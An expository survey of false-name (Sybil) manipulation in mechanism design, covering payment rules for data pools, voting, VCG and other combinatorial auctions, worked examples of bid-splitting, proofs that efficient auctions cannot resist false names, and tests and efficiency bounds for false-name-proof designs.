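# False-name manipulation: splitting bids, resources and data across fake identities

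## One participant, several names: the problem and the concepts it needs

A false-name manipulation occurs when one participant enters a system under two or more identities and gains by it. This can happen wherever a system allocates goods, votes, money or credit to accounts and nobody can check who controls them. Economic theorists studied the problem early on in internet auctions, and computer scientists call it a Sybil attack. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists research on it in voting, matching, peer-to-peer file-sharing, cryptocurrency giveaways and data sharing for machine learning, among other settings.

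A hypothetical data pool divides 8,000 dollars equally among its accounts. Eight people contribute data through one account each, so each receives 1,000 dollars. If one of them opens two more accounts and spreads the same data over all three, the pool pays each of the ten accounts 800 dollars. That contributor now collects 2,400 dollars for the same data, and each of the other seven loses 200. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) includes this payment rule in a benchmark with eight data providers and reports the same ratio of pay after the split to pay before it, 2.40.

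The other seven can do the same. If everyone opens three accounts, there are 24 of them, each person is back at 1,000 dollars, and each has a reason to open a fourth. In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) write the payoff in such a contest as Rx/(x + y), where R is the reward, x the number of identities one player reports and y the number everyone else reports. If identities are free, a player always gains by adding another, so no number is best. If all the players are strategic, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that in every outcome at least one player could gain by changing only their own choice.

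### Truthful reports under one name

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and payments. Auctions, elections and schemes for sharing revenue are all mechanisms. Each participant has a type, which is private information such as how much an item is worth to her. She also has a utility, which in an auction is the value of what she receives minus what she pays. An outcome is efficient if it maximizes the total value to all participants.

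Efficiency depends on honest reports, but participants often have reason to misreport. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, give the example of an auction in which the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays that bid. A bidder who values the item at 100 dollars offers only 70, hoping to win cheaply. A more cautious rival who values it at 90 offers 80 and wins, even though the first bidder values the item more.

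The usual remedy is to make honesty a dominant strategy, a choice that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other participants do. A mechanism with this property is strategy-proof. The standard example is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Her bid determines whether she wins but not the price, so she has no reason to misstate what the item is worth to her. Designers usually also want individual rationality, which means that an honest participant never ends up worse off than if she had stayed away.

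None of this protects against extra names. Majority voting between two alternatives is strategy-proof, because a voter with one ballot never gains by casting it for the option she likes less. But suppose one voter prefers A and two prefer B. As Conitzer and Yokoo point out, the supporter of A can register two more identities and win the election three to two, even though every ballot she casts is sincere.

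### The identifier model

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) formalized false-name bidding in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*. A combinatorial auction sells several goods at once and accepts bids on bundles. Bidder i has a type θᵢ that only she knows. If she receives the bundle B and a money transfer tᵢ (negative when she pays), her utility is v(B, θᵢ) + tᵢ. The empty bundle is worth zero, and adding goods never lowers a bundle's value.

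Yokoo and colleagues add a set M of identifiers, such as e-mail addresses, to this standard set-up. Bidder i holds a non-empty subset of them, φ(i), and each identifier belongs to exactly one bidder. The set φ(i) is also private, so each bidder knows only her own identifiers, and the auctioneer doesn't know who owns which. A bidder can therefore pose as several people, but she can't impersonate another real bidder.

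Under each of her identifiers, the bidder declares either a type, which may be true or false, or 0, which means the identifier does not participate. An identifier that declares 0 wins nothing and pays nothing. The bidder pays the total owed by all her identifiers and receives everything they win. She values these goods as a single bundle, so if one identifier wins a left glove and another wins the matching right glove, she values them as a pair.

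A mechanism is false-name-proof if, for every bidder, the strategy (θᵢ, 0, …, 0) is dominant. With this strategy, she declares her true type under one identifier and leaves the rest unused. Dominance means that no other use of her identifiers would serve her better, whatever the other participants report, including under false names of their own.

This definition implies both strategy-proofness and individual rationality. Under a false-name-proof mechanism, honest participation must do at least as well as every alternative. One alternative is lying under a single identifier, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. Another is declaring 0 under every identifier, which yields a utility of zero, so honest participation must yield at least zero and the mechanism is individually rational.

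If the definition of false-name-proofness also requires that people be willing to take part, it excludes rules that resist fake accounts but drive honest participants away. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) treats the two requirements separately and describes one such rule, which chooses voter 1's least favourite alternative whenever voter 1 votes and a status quo otherwise. Nobody gains from casting repeated ballots under this rule, so a designer who checked only for duplicate accounts would approve it, even though voter 1 would do well to stay at home.

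Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that, if voters are never indifferent between two different alternatives, the two requirements together imply that a second identical ballot never changes the result. Suppose a voter casts a duplicate ballot under a new name. Immunity to false names implies that she likes the outcome without the duplicate at least as much as the outcome with it. The participation requirement, applied to the new name, implies that a voter with the same preferences likes the outcome with the duplicate at least as much as the outcome without it. Since she is never indifferent between different alternatives, the two outcomes must be the same. A rule that meets both requirements therefore can't respond to how many people hold a given view, which excludes majority rule.

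Papers define immunity to false names differently, and the definition affects how strong a theorem is. Bonifacio and Fioravanti use "false-name-proof" for immunity to repeated copies of the same ballot and "strongly false-name-proof" for immunity to any mixture of ballots. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) call an auction Sybil-proof if no bidder gains by adding one fake bidder while bidding truthfully from her own account. They state truthfulness as a separate condition. A narrower definition of immunity strengthens a proof that no good mechanism exists but weakens a proof that a particular mechanism is safe.

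A mechanism that lets people use many names cannot achieve any outcome in dominant strategies that a truthful mechanism cannot. Yokoo and colleagues show that the revelation principle, the theorem that lets designers consider only truthful mechanisms, still holds when participants can use false names. A participant's private information now includes her identifiers, so in a fully general mechanism she would have to report those as well as her type. If the intended outcome does not depend on how many identifiers each person holds, reporting types is enough.

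### No partner needed

False names resemble collusion, since in both cases several bidders act together. Yokoo and colleagues describe false-name bids as a very restricted subclass of collusion that is easier to carry out online. Creating a false name takes only an e-mail address, while a bidding ring has to find partners and keep them loyal. Pan and colleagues add that colluders generally want different things and that theorists usually study them in a fixed population, whereas fake accounts are new arrivals with exactly the same preferences as their creator. Conitzer and Yokoo draw the line at identity checks. Someone who passes a check with a willing friend's documents is colluding, someone who uses a stranger's documents is committing identity theft, and mechanisms designed against false names cover neither case.

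Although false names are a special case of collusion, the standard notion of resistance to collusion does not include resistance to false names. Under that notion, a mechanism is group-strategy-proof if no group can deviate from the truth in a way that benefits at least one member and harms none. Yokoo and colleagues show that the two properties are independent by giving one example in each direction.

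The first example has two goods and two bidders. Bidder 1 values the first good at 10, the second at 9 and both together at 18. Bidder 2 has the same values with the goods swapped. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction picks the allocation with the highest total declared value and charges each winner the loss she causes the others. If both bid honestly, each wins her favourite good and pays 8, because her rival would otherwise have had both goods, worth 18, and now has one worth 10. Each is left with a utility of 2. If both claim not to want their second choice, neither causes the other any loss, so both pay nothing and each has a utility of 10. The auction is therefore not group-strategy-proof. It is still false-name-proof for bidders who, like these, regard the goods as substitutes. The joint lie works because each bidder drops her bid for the other's favourite good, and a bidder who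 adds bids under false names can't make her rival do that.

In the other example, the seller of a single item posts a price p and draws the winner at random from everyone who bids above it. The rule is group-strategy-proof because a group can help one member only if another stands aside and gives up a chance at a profitable purchase. Yet a lone bidder can multiply her chances by entering under ten names. Yokoo and colleagues acknowledge that the lottery falls outside their formal model, which has no randomness. Group-strategy-proofness rules out plans that every member of a group would agree to. A bidder who controls all the names needs no one else's agreement, and she can add names that were not part of the population.

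### The same problem in distributed systems

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur approaches the problem from computer security. Peer-to-peer systems often store a file on several machines so that no single faulty machine can destroy it. That protection fails if the machines are really one machine using several names. Douceur distinguishes the entity, the actual participant, from the identity, the persistent label that others see. He asks how a system could establish that two identities belong to two entities.

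A trusted agency could vouch for newcomers. Without one, the system can test them directly, and the only convincing test is a task that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles at once. Douceur proves two limits on such tests. An entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants, so a machine fifty times as powerful as the weakest can hold fifty identities. And if the system doesn't test all identities simultaneously, the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass the test for any number of identities.

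The alternative is to let accepted identities vouch for new ones. If q accepted identities must vouch for each new one, any q faulty entities can admit as many fictitious identities as they like. If the honest participants run their tests at different times, even a single weak machine can get multiple identities accepted by presenting a different one to each group of q participants. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, it can get 100 identities accepted.

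Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, unless participants have nearly equal resources and the whole system coordinates its checks. He considers these conditions unrealistic at scale. The authority can be easy to overlook, as when a system identifies machines by their internet addresses and so relies on whoever allocates them.

In mechanism design, Conitzer and Yokoo accept that people can take part many times and look for rules under which doing so brings no benefit. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna compare the different traditions by the cost c of creating an identity. Ordinary mechanism design in effect assumes that c is infinite for everyone, while most work on false-name-proofness sets it to zero. Research on Sybil attacks tends to assume that one attacker can create identities cheaply and that everyone else is honest.

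### Inventing, dividing, copying

Extra names can carry different things, and a rule that stops one use of them may reward another.

- **Inventing extra bids.** The additional names submit made-up reports: bids, ballots, product ratings. There is nothing behind them, so the participant can produce any number and give them any content.
- **Dividing a fixed resource.** The names share out something real, such as computing power, voting weight or a dataset cut into parts that don't overlap (a pure split). The total stays the same.
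- **Copying a resource.** Some things can sit under every name at once. A seller of photographs can submit the same picture, or a slightly altered one, from each account, which is replication.

Paying the pool's contributors per example instead of per account would remove the reward for splitting a dataset across accounts, but it would also reward them for submitting every example three times.

### Paying for what each participant adds

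A more careful pool would try to pay each contributor for what she adds. The theory for this comes from coalitional games. A coalitional game has a set N of n players and a function v, where v(S) is the value that coalition S could produce by itself and v(∅) = 0. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not include her is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

This number depends on who is already there. If two players are near-perfect substitutes, whichever arrives first adds a lot and the second adds almost nothing. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging a player's marginal contribution over all possible orders of arrival. The Banzhaf value instead averages over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other players, each equally likely. Both are semivalues, payments of the form

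φᵢ = Σ ω(n, |S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S without player i. The weights ω are non-negative, depend only on the size of the coalition and the number of players, and add up to 1 over all those coalitions. For a coalition of size s the Shapley weight is s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!, and the Banzhaf weight is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ whatever the size. As *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) explains, the Shapley value thus gives every coalition size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value favours middling sizes, simply because there are more coalitions of that size. Shapley payments always add up to v(N). Banzhaf payments in general do not.

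The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ in a game where three players, A, B and C, together produce a value of 1 and any smaller coalition produces nothing. The players can arrive in six orders, and only the last to arrive adds anything. Each player comes last in two of the six, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. A's Banzhaf value is the average of what A adds to each possible coalition of the others: nobody, B alone, C alone, and B with C. A adds 1 to the last of these and 0 to the rest, so the average is 1/4. B and C have the same Banzhaf value.

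Now suppose that A and B are two names for one agent. Conitzer and Yokoo describe an agent who owns two of three necessary resources, while a second agent owns the third. If each agent uses one name, this is a two-player game in which the players need each other, and both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value give each of them 1/2. If the first agent registers her two resources under separate names, the game becomes the three-player game above.

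| Payment rule | Her payment under one name | Her payment under two names | Split gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 1/2 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1 |

The split gain is the total that all of a participant's identities receive, divided by what she would receive under one. If it is above 1, she gains from using extra names. It was 2.40 in the opening example. The Shapley value, which many people regard as the fair way to share a joint product, does no better in that example than an equal split among accounts, because it gives each account the same share when every piece is essential.

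The split gain leaves out the cost of creating the names. It is also undefined when the honest payment is zero, which is common in auctions because an honest loser earns nothing. In that case one has to use the difference in utility instead, which is why Burnat and Davidson define both a difference and a ratio. A split gain of 1 in one game also does not make a rule false-name-proof, which requires that no participant gains by splitting in any game.

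In the table's Banzhaf result, the three payments after the split add up to only 3/4, so a quarter of the value goes to nobody. If the pool scales the payments up to distribute everything, each account gets 1/3 and the split gain is 4/3 again.

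## Testing whether an auction rewards extra names

Theorists have found conditions that can show an auction is false-name-proof for every possible set of bids, which trying out splits one at a time can't do. Most of this work concerns combinatorial auctions, in which the value of one good often depends on which others a bidder gets. For example, a phone company may need radio licences in two neighbouring regions and have no use for one alone. These licences are complements, and the company can bid on the pair without the risk of winning only one. If either licence would do and the second would add little, they are substitutes.

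### How the VCG auction sets payments

A VCG auction chooses the allocation with the highest total declared value, and each winner pays the loss she causes the other bidders. That loss is the highest total declared value the others could have reached without her, minus the total they get in the actual allocation.

Yokoo and colleagues give an example with two goods, X and Y. Each triple below lists a bidder's values for X alone, Y alone and both together. Bidder 1 has (7, 0, 7), bidder 2 has (0, 0, 12) and bidder 3 has (0, 7, 7). The best allocation gives X to bidder 1 and Y to bidder 3, for a total value of 14. Without bidder 1, the best allocation would give both goods to bidder 2, and the others' total value would be 12. With bidder 1 present, the others' total is only 7, all from bidder 3. Bidder 1 therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5, and so does bidder 3.

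Equivalently, each winner pays her bid minus a discount equal to the amount her presence adds to the total. Bidder 1 raises the total from 12 to 14, so she pays 2 less than her bid of 7. This discount is her marginal contribution to the total, and it equals her utility if she bids honestly.

Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* explains why honesty is a dominant strategy. A bidder's utility is her true value for what she wins, plus the others' declared value for what they win, minus a number that she can't influence. The auctioneer maximizes the total declared value, so if the bidder declares her true value, the auctioneer also maximizes her utility.

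Ausubel and Milgrom also report a uniqueness theorem. Under weak assumptions about bidders' possible values, VCG is the only direct auction in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy, the outcome is always efficient, and losers neither pay nor receive anything. A designer therefore can't fix a weakness in VCG by adjusting the payments without losing at least one of those properties.

### The same two goods for 12 or for 10

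Now suppose bidder 3 has no interest in the auction and bidder 1 has values (7, 7, 14). Bidder 2 still offers 12 for the pair. Under one name, bidder 1 wins both goods and pays 12, which leaves her a utility of 2.

If she bids 7 for X under one name and 7 for Y under another, the auctioneer receives the same bids as in the earlier example. Each name pays 5, so she gets the same two goods for 10 and her utility doubles to 4. Each bid states what the good is worth to her. The trick works because bidder 2 would win the pair if either name were removed, so each name gets a discount of 2, the full amount the two names together add to the total.

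More generally, let the names bid x and y against a rival who bids W for the pair, where x + y is above W but neither x nor y is. The names pay W − y and W − x, so the bidder saves x + y − W compared with the honest payment of W. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) gives another example, with bids of 6 and 5 against a rival's 8. The total payment falls from 8 to 5, and the saving of 3 matches the formula.

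The saving grows with the size of the false bids, so a bidder gains by exaggerating them. In an example by Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder offers 2 billion dollars for a pair of spectrum licences and nothing for one alone. A second bidder values a single licence at 0.5 billion and the pair at 1 billion, so she should lose. But she enters under two names, each of which bids 2 billion for one licence. Both names win and pay nothing, because either name's bid already matches the first bidder's offer for the pair, so the other name causes no further loss.

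### Why no efficient auction is immune

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof combinatorial auction is always efficient, whatever its payment rule. They assume that such an auction exists and derive a contradiction from a chain of bids. The letters b, c and d stand for values, and ε is a small positive number.

1. Bidder 1 has values (b, 0, b), bidder 2 has (0, 0, b + c) and bidder 3 has (0, b, b), where b is greater than c. Since 2b exceeds b + c, efficiency requires that bidder 1 get X and bidder 3 get Y.
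2. If bidder 1 declared only c + ε for X, she would still have to win, because b + c + ε exceeds b + c. Individual rationality caps her payment at c + ε in that case, since someone who truly valued X at c + ε must not lose by taking part. Strategy-proofness extends the cap to a bidder who declares b, who would otherwise declare c + ε and pay less. The same argument caps bidder 3's payment at c + ε.
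3. Now bidder 3 has no interest in the auction and bidder 1 has values (b, b, 2b). Efficiency gives her both goods. False-name-proofness caps her payment at 2(c + ε), because she could pose as the bidders 1 and 3 of step 1 and pay no more than that.
4. Finally, bidder 1 has values (d, d, 2d), where d is above c + ε but 2d is below b + c. Efficiency gives both goods to bidder 2, so bidder 1 has a utility of 0. But if she declares (b, b, 2b), she gets both goods for at most 2(c + ε), as in step 3. That is less than the 2d they are worth to her, so lying pays and the auction is not strategy-proof.

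With b = 7 and c = 5, bidder 2 offers 12 for the pair, as before. If d = 5.5 and ε = 0.1, the pair is worth 11 to bidder 1 in step 4, so she should lose to bidder 2. But by declaring 14, she can buy the pair for at most 10.20.

Only step 3 uses extra names. The other steps follow from efficiency, individual rationality and ordinary strategy-proofness. Efficiency alone requires a price of 12 for the pair, because bidder 1 should win it whenever it is worth more than 12 to her and never when it is worth less. Preventing a split requires a price of about 10, so no single price meets both requirements. The proof needs a bidder like bidder 2, who wants both goods or nothing. It doesn't assume that extra goods never lower a bundle's value or that the auction treats all identities alike.

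### When VCG is safe

Without such bidders, VCG can be both efficient and immune. Let U(S) be the highest total declared value that the auctioneer can reach with the bidders in S. This function is concave over bidders if, whenever T contains S,

U(T ∪ W) − U(T) ≤ U(S ∪ W) − U(S)

for every group of newcomers W. Newcomers then add no more to a large crowd than to a smaller one within it. Yokoo and colleagues prove that VCG is false-name-proof if this holds for every set of bidders with admissible types.

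Their proof compares what a bidder pays for the same goods under two names and under one. Let R be the set of other bidders, and call her two names 1 and 2. Under a single name, her discount is U(R ∪ {1, 2}) − U(R). Under two, she collects a discount for each name, measured with the other name present. The split therefore saves her

U(R ∪ {1, 2}) + U(R) − U(R ∪ {1}) − U(R ∪ {2}).

With concavity, a bidder who wins goods under two names does no better than if she had won the same goods under one. Bidding honestly under one name serves her at least as well as any other one-name bid that wins those goods, so splitting can't help her. Repeating the argument covers three or more names.

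Whether a bidder saves or loses money by using extra names depends on the rivals. Below, the bidder with values (7, 7, 14) faces the old rival and then a new one, who would pay 6 for either good alone and 6 for both together.

| Her only rival | Total without her | Total with one of her names | Total with both names | Payment under one name | Payment under two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 12 for the pair only | 12 | 12 | 14 | 14 − 2 = 12 | 14 − (2 + 2) = 10 |
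| Offers 6 for either good or for both | 6 | 13 | 14 | 14 − 8 = 6 | 14 − (1 + 1) = 12 |

Against the new rival, splitting doubles her payment. Each name keeps the rival from winning a good that the rival values at 6 on its own, so the auction charges each name 6.

Checking concavity directly means considering every possible set of bidders, so designers look for a condition on individual bidders. The standard one is gross substitutes, which means that when some prices rise, a bidder never drops a good whose price has not changed. Bidders for identical units satisfy it if each extra unit is worth no more to them than the one before.

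Ausubel and Milgrom explain why substitutes lead to concavity. When a newcomer joins and takes some goods, everyone else is affected as if the prices of those goods had risen. They then value the remaining goods at least as highly as before. The next newcomer therefore takes goods that the others would miss more, and adds less to the total.

Yokoo and colleagues reach the same result through submodularity over goods. This property means that, for a fixed set of bidders, the best total from bundle B plus the best total from bundle C is at least the best total from all the goods in either bundle plus the best total from the goods in both. If the property holds for every set of bidders, their total is concave. Gross substitutes for each bidder implies the property, but submodular values for each bidder do not guarantee it.

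Complements don't always make false names profitable. If every bidder wants the pair and nothing less, the auction is a second-price sale of one item, and Yokoo and colleagues note that concavity can hold. False names can become profitable when all-or-nothing bidders compete with people who want single goods. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if even one bidder's values violate the substitutes condition, some choice of values for the others makes false names profitable, even if each of the others values a bundle at the sum of its goods' separate values.

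### The guarantee covers bids, not just true values

Yokoo and colleagues require the declared types to satisfy the substitutes condition, so it isn't enough for an auctioneer to have good reason to think that the goods are substitutes for everyone likely to bid. They require this because honesty under one name must be best whatever the others report, including reports that make no sense for them.

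Suppose that bidder 2 values each good at 6 and the pair at 12. If she bids these values, bidder 1 pays 12 for the two goods whether she uses one name or two. If bidder 2 instead declares that she wants only the pair, bidder 1 can again cut her own payment to 10 by splitting her bid between two names. Bidder 2 loses the auction either way, so the false declaration doesn't hurt her. To keep the guarantee, the auctioneer has to refuse bids that treat goods as complements.

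VCG assumes that bidders can pay as much as they bid. Ausubel and Milgrom show that when budgets prevent this, honest bidding can stop being a dominant strategy, even without false names. The adaptive clinching auction is designed for bidders with budgets. It sells a divisible good as the price rises, and a bidder secures some of the remaining supply at the current price as soon as the other bidders' demand no longer covers all of it. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a bidder never gains by splitting in this auction, whatever values her identities report, as long as their declared budgets total no more than her true budget.

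On a blockchain, the auctioneer can enforce that limit by making each identity deposit its budget in advance. The limit matters a great deal for automated market makers, the setting that prompted the proof. These are programs that hold two assets and trade them at prices set by a formula. Zhang and colleagues show, using only one trader with one identity, that if traders can declare any budget, no deterministic mechanism of this type is both immune to manipulation and efficient, even by a weakened standard.

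### A price test for any auction

Other auctions need a more general test. Yokoo (2003), in *Characterization of Strategy/False-Name Proof Combinatorial Auction Protocols*, proves that every strategy-proof combinatorial auction can be described as offering each bidder a price for every bundle. These prices may depend on the other bidders' declarations but never on her own, and she receives the bundle she likes best at those prices. The hard part of designing such an auction is choosing prices so that no two bidders receive the same good.

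In VCG, the price of a bundle is the amount by which the other bidders' best total falls when they lose access to it. Against the rival who wants only the pair, the price is 12 for X, 12 for Y and 12 for both, because either good is worthless to her without the other.

Yokoo's additional conditions for false-name-proofness, as Zhao, Luo and colleagues restate them in *False-name-proof Combinatorial Auction Design via Single-minded Decomposition*, are these. Two bidders who face the same competing bids must face the same prices. And the auction must pass the following test. Run it on any set of bidders, pick any group among them, and let Bᵢ be the bundle that member i wins. Then

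Σ p(Bᵢ | everyone except i) ≥ p(all the Bᵢ together | everyone outside the group),

where p(B | others) is the price of B given the others' bids and the sum runs over the group. If the inequality ever fails, a bidder who wants the combined bundle could pose as the whole group and buy it more cheaply in pieces.

A designer who reads only one bidder's price list can miss the problem. On the VCG list above, buying X and Y separately appears to cost 24, twice the price of the pair. But once a second name bids 7 for Y, the price of X drops from 12 to 5, and the bid for X lowers the price of Y to 5 as well. VCG fails the test because two names pay 5 + 5 = 10 for items that would cost one name 12.

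This suggests a simpler check. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (Guo and Conitzer, 2012) shows that an auction is safe if a bundle never costs more than its separate parts on the same price list and no price ever falls when another bidder joins. In the 12-versus-10 example, VCG meets the first requirement but violates the second.

Some false-name-proof auctions let prices fall when a bidder joins. Zhao and colleagues show that when each bidder wants one particular bundle, this can happen only under strict conditions. A newcomer can't lower the price of any bundle that overlaps with the one she wants. She can lower other prices only if she wins something and pays for it, since otherwise anyone could invent her to lower prices without paying.

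### Testing who wins, without looking at payments

A designer may have decided who should win an auction but not what the winners should pay. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) identifies the allocation rules for which some payment rule makes the auction false-name-proof. If bidders may have any values and a high enough bid can always win a given bundle, such a payment rule exists exactly when the allocation rule satisfies two conditions.

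Weak monotonicity is the known condition for ordinary strategy-proofness. It requires that if a bidder wins a different bundle by declaring θ instead of θ′, a bidder of type θ values the switch to that bundle at least as much as a bidder of type θ′ does.

The sub-additivity condition concerns the use of extra names. When one name can win a bundle whole and several names can win it in pieces, a losing bid for the whole bundle must never exceed the sum of bids that would win the pieces. The losing bid can't exceed the price of the whole, or the loser would have wanted to buy it. That price can't exceed the total price of the pieces, or a bidder could save money by buying the pieces under several names. And the price of each piece can't exceed a bid that wins it.

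The condition gives a shorter proof that efficient auctions fail. Suppose a rival bids 10 for X and Y together. Under an efficient rule, a competing bid of 9.90 for the pair loses. Now suppose one name bids 8 for X and another bids 7 for Y. A bid of 3.10 would be enough to win X if the bid for Y stayed at 7, and 2.10 would be enough to win Y if the bid for X stayed at 8. These two amounts total 5.20, far less than the losing bid of 9.90, so no payment rule can make the efficient allocation rule resistant to false names.

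Todo and colleagues also applied their test to published auctions and found that two that researchers had believed to be false-name-proof were not. One, the Matsuo mechanism, is designed to detect winners who might be false names of a single bidder. If removing one winner would also remove another from the efficient allocation, the mechanism treats them as a suspicious group and makes them compete for their goods as a single bundle.

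Suppose a bidder values X at 9, a rival offers 10 for X and Y together, and another honest bidder offers 9 for Y. The two single-good bidders can beat the 10 only together, so the mechanism groups them. The bidder for X then has to beat the 10 alone, and she loses. If she adds two fake bids, 2 for X and 8 for Y, either real winner could drop out and the other would still win. The mechanism then finds no group, so she wins X for 2, and her fake names win and pay nothing.

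The other mechanism, GM-SMA, was also vulnerable to a fake bid that won nothing. Both mechanisms blocked the more obvious attack, in which each name buys part of a bundle, so a designer who tested only false names that win goods would have approved both.

### Walking away from a winning bid

All these tests assume that a bidder pays for whatever her names win, but online she can often abandon an account instead. Guo and Conitzer show that VCG can then reward someone who would gain nothing from ordinary false names. Suppose one bidder offers 4 for X and Y together, another offers 2 for Y, and a third values X at 1. The third bidder loses if she bids honestly, because 1 + 2 is less than 4. Extra names don't help if she pays for whatever they win, because any way of getting X would cost her at least 2.

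But suppose that she bids 1 for X under one name and 4 for Y under another. Both bids win. She pays nothing for X, because the other bids are worth 4 in total with or without her bid for it. She owes money for Y, which she doesn't want, so she abandons the e-mail account behind that bid without paying and keeps X for free.

An auction is false-name-proof with withdrawal if a bidder also cannot gain by bidding under several names and then abandoning some of them. Guo and Conitzer show that this is equivalent to ordinary false-name-proofness plus the requirement that an honest bidder's utility never rises when another bidder joins. In the price test, the combined bundle, priced with both the names she keeps and the names she abandons absent, must now cost no more than the pieces. For allocation rules, they add the condition that if a bid wins a bundle when an extra bidder is present, any higher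 bid for that bundle must win without her.

The Leveled Division Set mechanism, which is false-name-proof in the ordinary sense, violates that condition. In one version with three goods, a bid of 1.10 for X loses to a bid of 2.20 for X and Y. If someone also bids 2.90 for Y and Z, a bid of only 1.05 for X wins. Two other known mechanisms satisfy the condition, including the simplest, which sells all the goods as one bundle in a second-price auction but is considerably less efficient.

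The earlier condition, submodularity over goods, makes VCG immune even to the withdrawal attack. If bidders may also have values that simply add up across goods, the condition is necessary too, so a VCG auction that admits values violating it is open to the attack.

An auctioneer could try to stop withdrawals directly by requiring deposits or by rerunning the auction when a winner disappears, but Guo and Conitzer doubt both remedies. A small deposit may not deter anyone, while a large one keeps out honest bidders who would have to sell assets to raise it. Rerunning the auction can hurt bidders who did nothing wrong, and it may come too late if the goods have expired. It also lets a manipulator submit many bids, learn from the result roughly what the others bid, and withdraw all but the one that serves her best.

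## Choosing between an immune auction and an efficient one

No false-name-proof combinatorial auction is always efficient, so an auctioneer who can't check identities and wants to accept bids on any bundle has to choose between the two properties. She can run a false-name-proof auction, which sometimes misallocates goods even when everyone is honest, or she can run VCG, which finds the best allocation for the bids it receives, and accept that some of those bids will come from false names.

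Theorists compare the two using the worst-case efficiency ratio. For each set of bidders, they calculate the fraction of the highest possible total value that the auction achieves, and the ratio is the smallest such fraction over all possible sets. An auction with a ratio of 1/2 always achieves at least half of the possible value. Payments don't affect the ratio, because the seller receives whatever the bidders pay.

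### The most an immune auction can guarantee

Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, prove that a false-name-proof auction of m goods can't guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best total value. Besides individual rationality, they make three assumptions about the auction:

- **It is deterministic.** The same bids always lead to the same outcome, so there are no lotteries.
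- **It is symmetric.** Renaming the bidders or the goods doesn't change the prices.
- **It satisfies independence of irrelevant goods.** Suppose one bidder is winning everything, and the seller adds a good that only she wants. She still wins everything, at least if her bid is above some constant.

The proof constructs a set of bids for which the auction must allocate the goods badly. Suppose the auction's ratio is above zero, and bidder 0 offers 10 for all the goods together and nothing for anything less.

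1. Bidder 1 offers 9.90 for good 1, and nobody else bids. Bidder 0 must win. If good 1 were the only good, a bid of 9.90 couldn't beat a bid of 10, because then the loser of a tie at 10 could lower her bid to 9.90 and win. Adding goods that only bidder 0 wants doesn't change the winner.
2. Bidder 2 joins and offers 4.90 for good 2. Suppose she wins. Then a bidder who offered 9.90 for good 2 in her place would also win it and pay at most 4.90, since otherwise he would bid 4.90 instead. By symmetry, bidder 1 would then win good 1 for at most 4.90 too. So in step 1, where bidder 1 was losing, she could have added a false bid of 9.90 for good 2 and bought both goods for at most 9.80. Good 1 alone is worth 9.90 to her, so she would gain. Bidder 2 therefore can't win.
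3. Bidder 1 can't be the only winner either. If she were, someone who valued good 1 at 9.95 and was losing to bidder 0 could bid 9.90, invent bidder 2 and win for at most 9.90. This leaves bidder 0, who must win everything.
4. Bidders 3 to m join one at a time, and each offers 4.90 for a different good. The argument of steps 2 and 3 applies each time, so bidder 0 still wins everything.

The auction achieves a total value of 10. Selling the goods separately would have achieved 9.90 + 4.90(m − 1), or 54 with ten goods. As the bids for single goods rise towards 10 and 5, this second total approaches 5(m + 1), and the ratio of the auction's value to it approaches 10/(5(m + 1)) = 2/(m + 1).

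Each bidder in the proof wants only one particular bundle, so the limit holds even if the auctioneer knows that every bidder is of this type. Iwasaki and colleagues consider their assumptions mild and say that, as far as they know, all existing false-name-proof auctions meet them. They hoped to remove the condition about irrelevant goods in later work. The theorem doesn't cover auctions that use lotteries.

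### How close existing designs come

The Set auction sells all m goods as one bundle in a second-price auction, and its ratio is 1/m. The winner has the highest value for the whole bundle, and nobody can value a smaller bundle more than that. Since no allocation has more than m winners, the best possible total is at most m times the winner's value. The ratio gets arbitrarily close to 1/m when one bidder offers 10 for everything and m others each offer slightly less than 10 for a different good.

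More elaborate designs can do worse. The Minimal Bundle auction starts with the highest bidder but gives her only the smallest bundle she needs, so others can win the rest. If each bidder wants one particular bundle, it always does at least as well as Set, though its ratio is also 1/m. For bidders with more general values, the ratio is 0. Suppose one bidder values X at 100, Y at 2 and both at 100, while a rival values X at 99 and doesn't want Y. The first bidder takes Y for free, which gives her a utility of 2, because buying X for 99 would give her only 1. The rival would have to pay 100 for X, so X stays unsold and the total value is 2 instead of a possible 101.

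The Leveled Division Set auction uses reserve prices that the seller fixes in advance. If the only bidder values a good at slightly less than its reserve price, nothing is sold and the ratio is again 0. With two goods and no reserve prices, this auction is the same as Set.

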